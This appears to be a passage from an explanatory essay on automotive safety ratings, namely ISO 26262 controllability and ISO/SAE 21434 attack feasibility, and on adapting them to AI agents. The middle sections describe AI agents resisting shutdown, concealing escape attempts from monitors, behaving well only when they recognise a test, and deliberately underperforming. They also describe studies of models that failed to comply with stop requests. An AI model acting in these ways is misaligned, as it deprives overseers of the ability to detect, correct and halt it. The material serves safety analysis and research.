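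Most companies won't recruit 299 people for every malfunction and every version of a system, so they commonly rely on expert judgement to decide between C1 and C2. Galaske and colleagues tested whether experts are more consistent than ordinary drivers. They recruited 19 BMW employees who had worked on earlier controllability assessments and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance. Each participant drove through eight critical situations in a simulator and rated how disturbing they were. In one, the steering suddenly pulled to the right on a straight road.

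The spread of the two groups' ratings differed significantly in only one of the eight situations. The experts tended to give more severe ratings, but the difference was statistically significant in only three situations. The study had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so it can't show which group was more accurate. But it gives companies little reason to think that a few experts can replace a few hundred drivers.

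The choice of drivers for the test also matters, because the formula assumes a random sample of the people who will use the car. Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021), in *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, note that drivers with the same licence differ widely in age, skill and experience with automation. A test of the weakest legal drivers could give a different result from a test of average ones.

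### Drivers who only supervise

SAE grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed while the driver supervises. In a blog post, *ADAS Code of Practice* (2018), Philip Koopman observes that the safety argument for driver assistance typically ends with the driver being responsible for safety. The argument works only if the driver can take control of a system that may be malfunctioning. Koopman welcomes the checklists in the code of practice as a starting point but does not say whether they are sufficient for what he calls the very difficult human problems of levels 2 and 3.

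A simulator experiment in Germany suggests that drivers often lack this ability. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) describes how 32 drivers aged 24 to 46 used a level 2 system on a country road. They could take their hands off the wheel for up to 15 seconds before the car prompted them to touch it.

After almost nine kilometres without an error, the car entered a curve with a radius of 190 metres. European rules limit the sideways acceleration such a system may use to 3 m/s², too little to take that curve faster than about 86 km/h. The car drifted into the opposite lane, where an oncoming vehicle was 2.75 seconds from a collision. The warning to take over came about a third of a second after the car crossed the line. The researchers copied the drift from their own road tests of Volkswagen's and Tesla's systems.

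One of the 32 drivers had been steering manually, and none of the other 31 kept the car in its lane. Those 31 took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to react by steering, while earlier research suggests that surprised drivers who are already steering take 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. They spent some of the extra time moving their hands back to the wheel.

This result does not translate directly into a controllability class. The drivers noticed the problem only when the car was at or close to the line, so they had almost no chance of staying in the lane. But controllability depends on whether people can avoid the harm, here a collision, and even the slowest driver to react had about a second to steer back. In real traffic, the oncoming driver might also brake or swerve, which counts towards controllability too.

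The other malfunction in the experiment was unwanted braking. The car mistook a turning vehicle for an obstacle in its path and braked hard with a truck behind it. The driver could override the brakes only by pressing the accelerator, and 25 of the 32 drivers failed to do so. Half of the participants had read an information sheet, based on real manuals, explaining how to override the system. Even if all sixteen who had not read it failed, at least nine of the sixteen who had read it must also have failed. If the safety argument relied on the driver to override the brakes, the event would clearly be rated C3.

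The drivers knew they were in a simulator, and 32 people are too few for precise percentages. But the researchers had made the task fairly easy. The participants were relatively young, and nothing distracted them from the road.

Taking the wheel in time may not be enough either. Studies reviewed by Westerhuis and colleagues found that drivers need 1.14 to 15 seconds to take over from automation. Their driving is worst about 10 to 20 seconds after they take over, and it can take a minute to stabilize. A driver could therefore pass a test that ended when they took manual control, and then swerve into another lane.

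No standard has been agreed for a safe takeover. Westerhuis and colleagues suggest learning from drink-driving research. A study in Grand Rapids compared about 6,000 people involved in collisions with more than 7,000 who were not, and it gave legislators a basis for alcohol limits. Similar research could show how much swerving or delay after a takeover is too much, but it might require data from many automated cars already on the road.

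### When nobody is driving

A level 3 car drives itself but may ask a person to take over, while cars at levels 4 and 5 have to cope without one. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* argues that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 from level 3 upwards, because the person inside may be blind, disabled or untrained. Conversely, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* says that many of today's driver assistance systems can have a low ASIL because a driver is there to take over.

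With controllability fixed at C3, the level depends only on severity and exposure. Of the table's twelve severity and exposure combinations, nine are rated QM at C1 but only three at C3. Suppose a car could drift gently out of its lane or swerve violently, and both events are rated S3 and E4. If 99% of drivers could correct the drift and none could correct the swerve, the drift would be ASIL B and the swerve ASIL D, but both would be ASIL D in a car without a driver.

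The higher level for the drift is reasonable, since nobody is there to correct it. But the rating no longer shows that a backup system would have several seconds to respond to the drift and almost no time for the swerve.

C3 is also too pessimistic for some hazards. If a driverless car brakes for no reason, the driver behind can still stop, and ISO 26262 counts that driver's reaction towards controllability. Khastgir and colleagues rated their driverless pod anywhere from C0 to C3, rather than C3 by default, depending partly on how hard it could brake. This keeps the scale useful, but it counts the pod's braking towards controllability, which the original rating would not do if the braking relied on the pod's own safety mechanisms.

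### A fallback in place of the driver

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., June 2026) proposes replacing the driver's part in the rating with two other measures. Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

*Transferability* is the car's ability to hand over from its main driving system to a fallback that brings it to a safe state before a fault causes a hazardous event. The fallback must also avoid creating new dangers, as stopping in a tunnel would.

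| Class | Fallback | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Full backup that takes over without interruption | Consistently reaches a safe place |
| T1 | Reliable, with reduced performance | Stops on the shoulder or in another safe place |
| T2 | Works only under some conditions | Stops in its lane |
| T3 | None, or too slow | Unsafe or undefined |

To claim a controllability class, a company would have to state the fault, road conditions and deadline that the claim covers. It would also have to report how quickly the car detected the fault, where it stopped and how often it succeeded. The class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, so a few good results are not enough.

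Road conditions can make a fallback worse than its designers planned. Suppose a company designs a truck to pull onto the shoulder (T1), but roadworks sometimes block the shoulder and the truck has to stop in its lane (T2). Shinde and colleagues subtract the designed class from the achievable one, which gives a gap of 1. The company would then have to qualify its claim, do more testing or keep the truck off those roads. With a gap of 2 or more, the claim is invalid unless the company changes the design or the operating conditions.

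*Predictability* is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to a move of their own. It has four components: whether the vehicle moves as people would expect, whether its intention is clear, whether its signals match its movements, and whether it brakes or swerves without a visible reason. The worst component determines the class, from P0 to P3.

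The score for clear intention is 1 − H / log|G|, where |G| is the number of things the vehicle might be about to do and H is the entropy of the observer's beliefs, a measure of uncertainty. If a pedestrian thinks an approaching car is equally likely to yield or drive on, the score is 0. If the pedestrian is 90% sure that it will yield, the score is 0.53. The pedestrian also needs time to respond, so if they must decide within three seconds and need one second to respond, they have to understand the car's intention within two.

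Shinde and colleagues combine the two classes into a single number from 0 to 3. They start with the transferability class and add 1 for P2 or 2 for P3, capping the result at 3. A truck that has a reliable fallback (T1) but moves in ways that confuse cyclists in some places (P2) would get a 2, which corresponds to C2.

The paper leaves the practical effect of this number unclear. Engineers would report it in the controllability column of the risk assessment, where a lower number normally means a lower ASIL. But Shinde and colleagues say it does not replace the official class and that they are not proposing lower ASILs. If the number can't lower the level, the official rating still doesn't distinguish the drift from the swerve. If it can, a good fallback reduces the rigor required of the car, and perhaps of the fallback itself. Shinde and colleagues partly guard against this by ruling that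 a fallback that improves the rating generally can't also count towards meeting the resulting level.

The proposal has no experimental evidence yet. The paper does not rate any vehicle, and it leaves the thresholds for each class to later research. It presents the rule for combining the classes as one option. An alternative would take the worse of the two.

Transferability is easier to test than a driver's control of the car, because engineers can disable a sensor 299 times far more easily than they can recruit 299 people. A run of 299 safe stops would support a success rate of 99%, but only for one kind of fault in one set of conditions. The fallback would also have to survive whatever had disabled the main system.

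Koopman's point applies here too. An argument that relies on a fallback needs evidence that the fallback can take over, just as one that relies on the driver needs evidence about drivers.

### A malfunction that stays the same

All these methods assume that trying to control the vehicle does not change how it malfunctions. In the German experiment, the car followed the same path into the opposite lane until the driver intervened. Turning the wheel by five degrees or more switched the automation off and gave the driver control, but the designers had fixed that response in advance.

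The success of twenty test drivers is evidence about the next driver only if that driver will face the same malfunction. Tests of a fallback likewise assume that the main system will not interfere with the handover.

Shinde and colleagues warn that if developers reward a driving system for high predictability scores, it may learn to score well while its movements still confuse people. They want an independent monitor to judge how the vehicle actually behaves. A driving system trained this way has adapted to the measure, but it does not react to a particular person who is trying to take over. If it drove differently whenever someone reached for the wheel, a carmaker could no longer assume that the next driver would face the same behavior as the first twenty.

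## Controllability when the system may resist intervention

Unlike a faulty steering motor, an AI agent may read a message telling it to stop, or infer that one is coming, and change its behavior in response. Its controllability therefore depends partly on the agent itself, whereas the automotive rating is based only on what people can do.

### Noticing, acting in time and acting effectively

To avert harm, someone has to notice the problem, act in time and do something that works. The chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

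P(averted) = P(noticed) × P(in time, if noticed) × P(effective, if in time)

If each of the three steps has a 95% chance of success, the product is about 86%. That puts the event in C3, the worst controllability class, even though no single step looks weak. To reach the 99% that C1 requires, each step has to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

An AI agent's own behaviour can affect all three steps:

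| Step | Car drifting out of its lane | AI agent working on hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The driver sees and feels the drift | Staff may rely on the agent's own account of its work |
| Act in time | Speed and road layout set the deadline | The agent's pace and choice of moment set the deadline |
| Act effectively | The car responds to the wheel as its engineers designed | A request to stop works only if the agent complies or something outside it enforces the stop |

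Time matters more for software than for most machines. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) define loss of control inside an AI company as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. Working from developers' published documents, they question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act. An agent that wrongly deleted one patient record a second would delete 1,800 in that time.

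The agent's influence on whether anyone notices can be just as large. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models an agent that makes repeated attempts at a task. An attempt can end in "escape", meaning an action that takes effect outside the agent's permitted limits. The agent may also stop by itself, or a monitor may stop it. If the agent can't complete the task within its limits and can keep trying indefinitely, the probability of eventual escape is

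e / (e + g + d)

where e, g and d are the chances, at each attempt, of escape, of the agent stopping itself and of the monitor stopping it.

Suppose an agent keeps trying to escape until it succeeds or is caught, with a 1% chance of escaping and a 9% chance of being caught on each attempt. It eventually escapes in 10% of cases. If it conceals its attempts so well that the monitor catches only 1%, it eventually escapes in 50% of cases, although it is no better at escaping on any single attempt. If the monitor still caught 9% but the agent gave up on 10% of attempts, it would escape in only 5% of cases.

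Bouke also splits e into the chance that the agent attempts something outside its limits and the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Of 22 publicly documented incidents from January 2025 to September 2026, 13 involved agents that continued rather than stopped. In 20, the agent attempted an action outside its limits and the environment let it take effect.

### Interventions that fail when people need them

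Suppose an agent acts harmfully in 1% of its tasks, and intervention fails 10% of the time. If the two are independent, the agent causes harm that intervention fails to stop in 0.1% of tasks. But if intervention fails in 90% of the tasks where the agent acts harmfully, this happens in 0.9% of tasks, nine times as often.

The overall failure rate can hide this difference, because it is still 10% if intervention fails in about 9.2% of the harmless tasks. From the 1% and 10% figures alone, an analyst can conclude only that the joint risk is between zero and 1%.

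Many car faults can fairly be assumed to be independent of the driver's ability to respond. A worn sensor, for example, doesn't slow the driver's reflexes. With an AI agent, misalignment may cause both the harmful action and the failed intervention, because a misaligned agent has a reason to avoid interruption while it pursues its aim.

A high success rate in routine stops is weak evidence that operators can stop an agent from doing harm. Suppose operators stop an agent 10,000 times a year, nearly always for ordinary reasons such as a cancelled task, and only ten of the stops interrupt a harmful action. If every routine stop works but nine of the other ten fail, the overall success rate is 99.91%, which is within C1. The success rate for the ten harmful actions, which the rating is supposed to cover, is only 10%, which is C3.

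More routine stops would not help, because an agent loses very little by stopping a task that nobody wants any more. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly argue that standard reliability calculations, such as the mean time between failures, fall short when the system itself can discover and exploit new ways to fail.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Research on why an agent might resist correction predates today's AI agents. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

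The simplest case is an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It earns points for its task if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does, but that fixed reward is hard to choose.

Suppose the task is worth 10 points and the programmers will press the button with probability 50%. For a cost of 1 point of task value, the agent can lower that probability to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected points are:

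| Shutdown reward | Leave the button alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent does best by preventing shutdown when the reward for shutdown is 4, and by causing it when the reward is 20. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent with the higher reward might deliberately do harm to get its button pressed. Leaving the button alone is best only when the reward is close to the value of the task, in this case between 7.75 and 10.25. If the agent lost nothing by influencing the button, only a reward exactly equal to the task's value would remove the incentive to do so.

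An agent that expects exactly as much utility from shutting down as from continuing is indifferent to shutdown. Corrigibility requires more than indifference, because an indifferent agent has no particular reason to repair a broken shutdown button. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements: the agent must shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, build only new agents that also obey, and otherwise do its job well.

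They also advise against penalizing an agent for deception when it already has a reason to deceive, since it would then look for forms of deception that the penalty does not cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024) take the opposite approach in *Shutdown-seeking AI* and propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If such a system escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. They discuss the objection that it might manipulate people into shutting it down (as in the table's last row), but think the problem is less serious than it looks.

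### The off-switch game

An agent may also accept correction because it thinks the person correcting it knows something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

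Say the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The robot's options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Deferring to a perfect overseer yields 0.6, because the overseer allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the overseer is rational, a robot of this kind never does better by disabling its off switch, and strictly prefers to defer to the overseer if it thinks its planned action could be either good or bad.

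Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring yields 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e, which simplifies to 0.6 − e. When e is above 0.4, the robot does better by acting at once, which yields 0.2.

The error rate a robot will tolerate in its overseer depends on how confident the robot is. If it believes the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, it does better by deferring only when the overseer's error rate e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure will defer only to an overseer who is wrong less than 1% of the time. An overseer who is right 95% of the time could control a robot that is 60% sure but not one that is 99% sure, even with the same off switch.

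The robot's confidence may also be mistaken. If it is 99% sure but the true probability is 60%, it bypasses the 95% overseer and averages 0.2, when deferring would have averaged 0.55. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which programmers' errors in setting up an agent's reward remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. The agent can therefore lose this incentive when it has misunderstood what people want, which is when they most need the off switch.

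*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to cases where the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't. Giving either of them more information can make the AI either more or less likely to defer to the human.

A controllability rating based on the off-switch game would need the overseer's error rate, the agent's confidence and some evidence that the confidence is justified. The usual test with twenty drivers measures only people's performance. The rating would also have to distinguish averting harm from obeying a command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child a big red off switch. The argument also assumes that the agent is trying to benefit the human, which may not be true of a misaligned agent.

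### Useful agents and patient agents

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper does not assume that the agent wants what people want.

Thornley begins with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which does not know it can be switched off and could not prevent it. Whether MuZero shuts down depends only on what people want. If an agent knows about the off switch and can interfere with it, the outcome also depends on what the agent wants. The automotive controllability scale was built for machines that, like MuZero, cannot resist intervention.

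Thornley proves three theorems about agents with a shutdown button, each under conditions that seem harmless. The first is that agents that prefer the button pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent the pressing accordingly. The second is that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The third is that agents patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

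A patient agent has more reason to resist shutdown than an impatient one. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point now to avoid a shutdown, which would raise its chance of earning 10 points later by 50 percentage points. If it values future points at a tenth of present ones, the expected gain is worth 0.5 points to it now, so it will not avoid the shutdown. If it values them at 90%, the gain is worth 4.5 points, so it will. An impatient agent would be easier to stop but would also be poor at any long project, such as reorganising a hospital's records over several months.

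Developers want agents that can handle long projects. If Thornley's conditions hold, the qualities that make an agent more useful, such as patience, also tend to make it harder to control. A controllability rating from an earlier, less patient version would then be a poor guide to its successor.

### Models that recognise a test

When twenty drivers are tested in a simulator, the simulated fault cannot detect the test, but an AI model might. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, which makes test results less trustworthy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, also describes models that distinguish tests from real use. It lists how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks as a gap in the evidence.

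Suppose a model would act harmfully in 1% of tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 70% of tests, developers will measure a rate of 0.3%. If it recognises 99%, they will measure 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in that figure but not the bias.

A model may recognise a test or a monitor without acting on that knowledge. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) measured awareness and action separately in 13 frontier models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation, including whether anyone was monitoring them, but 0.21 for sabotaging the monitoring.

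These are two of the 13 aspects that the study measured using 29 tasks. The aspects are grouped into three factors: motives that diverge from what people intend, capability to do harm, and evasion of monitoring. Huang and colleagues averaged the aspects within each factor and multiplied the three averages to get an overall loss-of-control score, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. The score is an index, so 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of losing control.

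The researchers then checked whether the score predicted behaviour in longer simulated tasks. They wrote 20 versions of each of 20 risk scenarios, for a total of 400 cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and an older model, GPT-4.1, missed it when checking the record afterwards. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. Across all 260 pairs of a model and a scenario, the correlation was 0.57.

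Squaring these figures shows that the score accounts for about 70% of the variation between models and about a third of the variation between the pairs. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting what a given model will do in a given situation, and a controllability rating requires that prediction. Capability alone did not explain the ranking, since GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having a similar capability score.

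Thirteen models are a small sample, and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Even if all thirteen were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. The scenarios were simulated, and in the examples that Huang and colleagues print, the instructions push the model towards the harmful objective, so some failures may reflect obedience more than motive. The models are also no longer the latest. The newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.2, and other researchers had tested GPT-5.6-Sol a month earlier.

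The score also has the same kind of weakness as multiplying 1% by 10%. Because it multiplies averages, it comes out the same whether a model's bad motives and its evasion appear in the same situations or in different ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves such interactions open.

### The case that present systems are easy to stop

Some philosophers doubt that shutdown is such a hard problem. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks what it would take to show that agents will resist shutdown when their actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe.

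A common argument for expecting an AI system to resist shutdown is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that these can outweigh the advantage of staying on. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals, such as running a hospital well. Someone who expects resistance therefore has to say which goals the agent will have and how much weight it will give them.

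Thorstad also questions whether an agent's general preferences show how it will respond when asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, yet drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent could prefer in general to keep working but prefer to stop once asked.

In controlled experiments, some models have resisted shutdown. Thorstad thinks this evidence is too limited to support a prediction about catastrophes. The most comprehensive study used a single task in which continuing would have done no significant harm, and most of the resistance came from one of its 13 models. When researchers at Google DeepMind gave three leading models clearer instructions, the resistance disappeared.

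Larger and more recent tests partly support the sceptics. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of software work and observed how seven current models responded. They tested each model on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of trials in the three collections. For GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, the rate never exceeded 0.3%.

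Those two models would easily qualify for C1 under the thresholds for drivers. But the tests were mostly like routine stops. The models were working on goals that people had given them, and Biyani and colleagues point out that misaligned goals acquired in training might lead to more resistance. Their test also begins only once the request has arrived, so it would not penalize an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one.

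Compliance also depended on whether the models could verify the request. Without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on one collection rose from 0% to 23%. Obeying every stop request would not solve this, because unauthorised people could then stop the agent too. In a separate test with unauthorised requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases.

Agreeing to stop is also different from stopping. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, distinguish an agent's decision to obey from whether the system, including any subagents it has created, has shut down. Biyani and colleagues measured the decision to obey.

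One collection, made up of recorded sessions with real developers, did address the problem of recognisable tests. Two other AI models judged how likely each record was to be a test. They gave the developer sessions an average of 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave a separate set of records of genuine use, and lower than the 0.95 and 0.98 they gave the two collections based on benchmarks. The tested models still complied in the great majority of trials.

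The sceptics are probably right about ordinary requests to today's best models, but that doesn't mean the risk is low. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the available studies and found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, but attributed this to immature tests. Bouke found that only 20 of 102 safety evaluations recorded both whether an agent overstepped its limits and whether it stopped safely. Without both, nobody can tell how often agents that overstep their limits also fail to stop safely.

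### Three ways to change the rating

The simplest change would be to rate every AI agent C3, as some engineers recommend for self-driving cars. Nobody would have to predict how an agent will react, and no developer could get a lower level by citing a record of routine stops. But an agent that can only suggest appointment times to a clerk would then get the same class as one with administrator access to a hospital's servers, even though the clerk can stop the first agent by ignoring it. If exposure were also fixed at E4 for agents that can wait for an opportunity, severity alone would determine their level, and every hazard that could kill someone would get ASIL D.

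Rating controllability on worst-case behaviour would preserve the distinction between the two agents. Assessors would ask how often people could avert the harm if the agent used all its abilities to stop them, much as security engineers assess an attacker. Suppose an agent resists in 1% of dangerous cases, and intervention fails 90% of the time when it resists and 1% of the time when it doesn't. Intervention then succeeds about 98% of the time on average, which is C2, but only 10% of the time in the worst case, which is C3. The suggestion-only agent could still get C1, because the clerk would make the decision even if the agent did all it could to resist.

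Worst-case ratings require no judgement about what the agent wants, an advantage they share with the deployment limits that Stix and colleagues recommend. But assessors have to know what an agent could do, and a model might deliberately underperform when they test it. The ratings also ignore disposition, so two equally capable agents get the same class even if one is much less inclined to resist. As agents become more capable, more of them will be rated C3.

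Soares and colleagues would object to relying on outside limits alone. They consider it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, because it may find a way around limits that looked solid. Their objection favours the last option, dropping the controllability rating and requiring evidence about the agent's dispositions instead. Developers would have to show that the agent accepts correction, reports its actions honestly and does not try to influence whether anyone stops it.

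Such evidence could give developers a reason to change the agent itself. When Huang and colleagues trained one Qwen model on the weaknesses they had found, its average failure rate in the risk scenarios fell from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect brought it down to 22%. This is progress, but a model that still fails in more than a fifth of such cases would be far from C1, and these figures are uncertain because some models recognise tests. A mathematical argument could help if it identified a property that rules out resistance, but developers would then have to show that the trained agent has that property. The ASIL table would also need replacing, because its levels depend on all three ratings.

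Worst-case behaviour is the best basis for the rating, and evidence about an agent's dispositions should count only towards meeting the level that results. ISO 26262 already treats a car's own safety mechanisms this way, and an agent's willingness to stop is also a safety mechanism inside the system. Counting that willingness in the rating would lower the standard of proof for it, even though the rating depended on it. Under the recommended approach, the developer of a highly capable agent starts from C3 and has to show that the agent accepts correction in dangerous cases, including ones it does not recognise as tests.

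## Attack feasibility: rating an adversary instead of a situation

The question of what an agent could do at its worst resembles one that security engineers ask about human attackers. For cars, they follow ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard published in August 2021. Instead of exposure, they rate *attack feasibility*, which is how easily someone could carry out an attack.

### The attacker picks the moment

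Exposure ratings assume that a malfunction and a dangerous situation coincide by chance. An attacker can wait for the situation, like the agent that waits for the hospital's backup server to open, so the situation's rarity gives no protection. *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hazard analysis, which deals with accidental harm, from threat analysis, which deals with intended harm.

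Security engineers also consider timing, but from the attacker's side. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) updates a risk assessment method that several automotive companies use. Its scale for how long a target is open to attack uses the classes rare, sporadic and frequent for moments that the attacker cannot trigger. The top class, unlimited, covers functions that are always active or that the attacker can activate. A function that owners use once a year would have a low exposure rating under ISO 26262, but it belongs in the top class here if an attacker can switch it on.

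### From asset to risk value

The assessment starts with an *asset*, something in the vehicle worth protecting. In an example from Lautenbach and colleagues, the asset is the computer that controls a truck's engine. A *damage scenario* is a harmful result, such as the truck slowing down when already below the speed limit. A *threat scenario* is a way of causing that result, such as altering the computer's software. Analysts then work out the *attack paths*, the sequences of steps that would make the threat scenario happen.

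They rate the impact of each damage scenario on safety, finances, vehicle functions and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. According to *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022), the safety rating follows the scheme in ISO 26262. ISO 26262 has no ratings for the other three, so if an AI agent erased a bank's assets without hurting anyone, the damage could be rated severe under this standard and S0 under ISO 26262.

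Combining the four categories into one score can hide a serious injury, which keeping them separate avoids. HEAVENS 2.0 gives each category 0, 1, 10 or 100 points and takes a weighted average, scaled to between 0 and 1. The truck example adds the fleet owner's losses as a fifth category, with the same weight as safety. There, an attack with the worst possible safety score and no other harm would average 0.43, just below the 0.45 threshold for a severe impact, so it would rate only major.

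Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues found that some methods for rating attacks include controllability and others don't. EVITA, a project that influenced the standard, considered whether the driver could control the vehicle during an attack. A later method, TARA+, adds driver controllability to the impact rating. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) objects that this works only if a driver can intervene, which rules out cars at automation levels 4 and 5.

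Each attack path gets a feasibility rating from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest one. Analysts then combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces the standard's example matrix:

| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
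|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The company can avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it. Unlike an ASIL, a risk value does not come with a set of engineering requirements. In *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci criticise the lack of thresholds for action, which lets two companies treat the same risk differently. Lautenbach and colleagues would accept a risk value of 1 or 2 in most cases.

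### Five factors

In the attack-potential method, engineers score five things that an attack requires and add up the points. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, and *Risk Assessment Graphs* list the same values, which the standard offers as examples:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a month 4, up to six months 17, longer 19 |
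| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, preparing the attack and carrying it out. The window of opportunity describes the access the attacker needs.

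Suppose an attack would take an expert (6) three weeks (4), with restricted information (3), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 18, which means medium attack feasibility. If the impact is major, the risk value is 3.

If the work took six weeks instead of three, the time score would rise from 4 to 17 and the total to 31. Feasibility would fall to very low and the risk value to 1. This is by far the largest step in the table. An attack that takes more than a month can never have a high feasibility rating, even if a layman could do it with public information and standard tools.

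The standard also describes two quicker methods. The first considers only where the attacker has to be. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low if the attacker needs local access and very low if the attacker needs physical access. The second uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry scale for software flaws, which multiplies values for the attacker's position, the attack's complexity, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to take part.

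Breier and Hou calculate that an attack requiring physical access scores at most 0.91 on the CVSS formula, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both quick methods therefore give every such attack the lowest rating, however well the component is protected. Costantino and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the three methods neither equivalent nor interchangeable.

### One attack, four ratings

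The attack-potential method can distinguish strong protection from weak, but its result also depends on who the analysts assume is attacking. Breier and Hou scored one difficult physical step against a component without special protection. For the first person to attempt it, the step totals 27 points, which gives a feasibility rating of very low. Once someone has published a working procedure, a follower needs about a week, and the total falls to 11 for the vehicle's owner, who has unlimited access, 15 for a workshop employee, and 21 for a stranger with only minutes or hours of access. These totals cover all four feasibility ratings, although the step and the component are the same.

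Practitioners report similar trouble. Breier and Hou cite engineers writing from a supplier's perspective, who found that the method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality. The engineers noted in particular that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently. Users of the original HEAVENS method also struggled with this factor, so Lautenbach and colleagues split it into how close the attacker must get and how long the target is open to attack. Their paper doesn't test whether this makes ratings more consistent.

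Analysts also disagree about how to score an attack with several steps. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) takes the highest expertise that any step requires, while *Risk Assessment Graphs* adds up the steps' points. If an attack has two steps with identical requirements, worth 11 points each, taking the highest requirement for each factor gives 11 points, which means high feasibility, but adding the steps gives 22, which means low feasibility.

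### When AI helps the attacker

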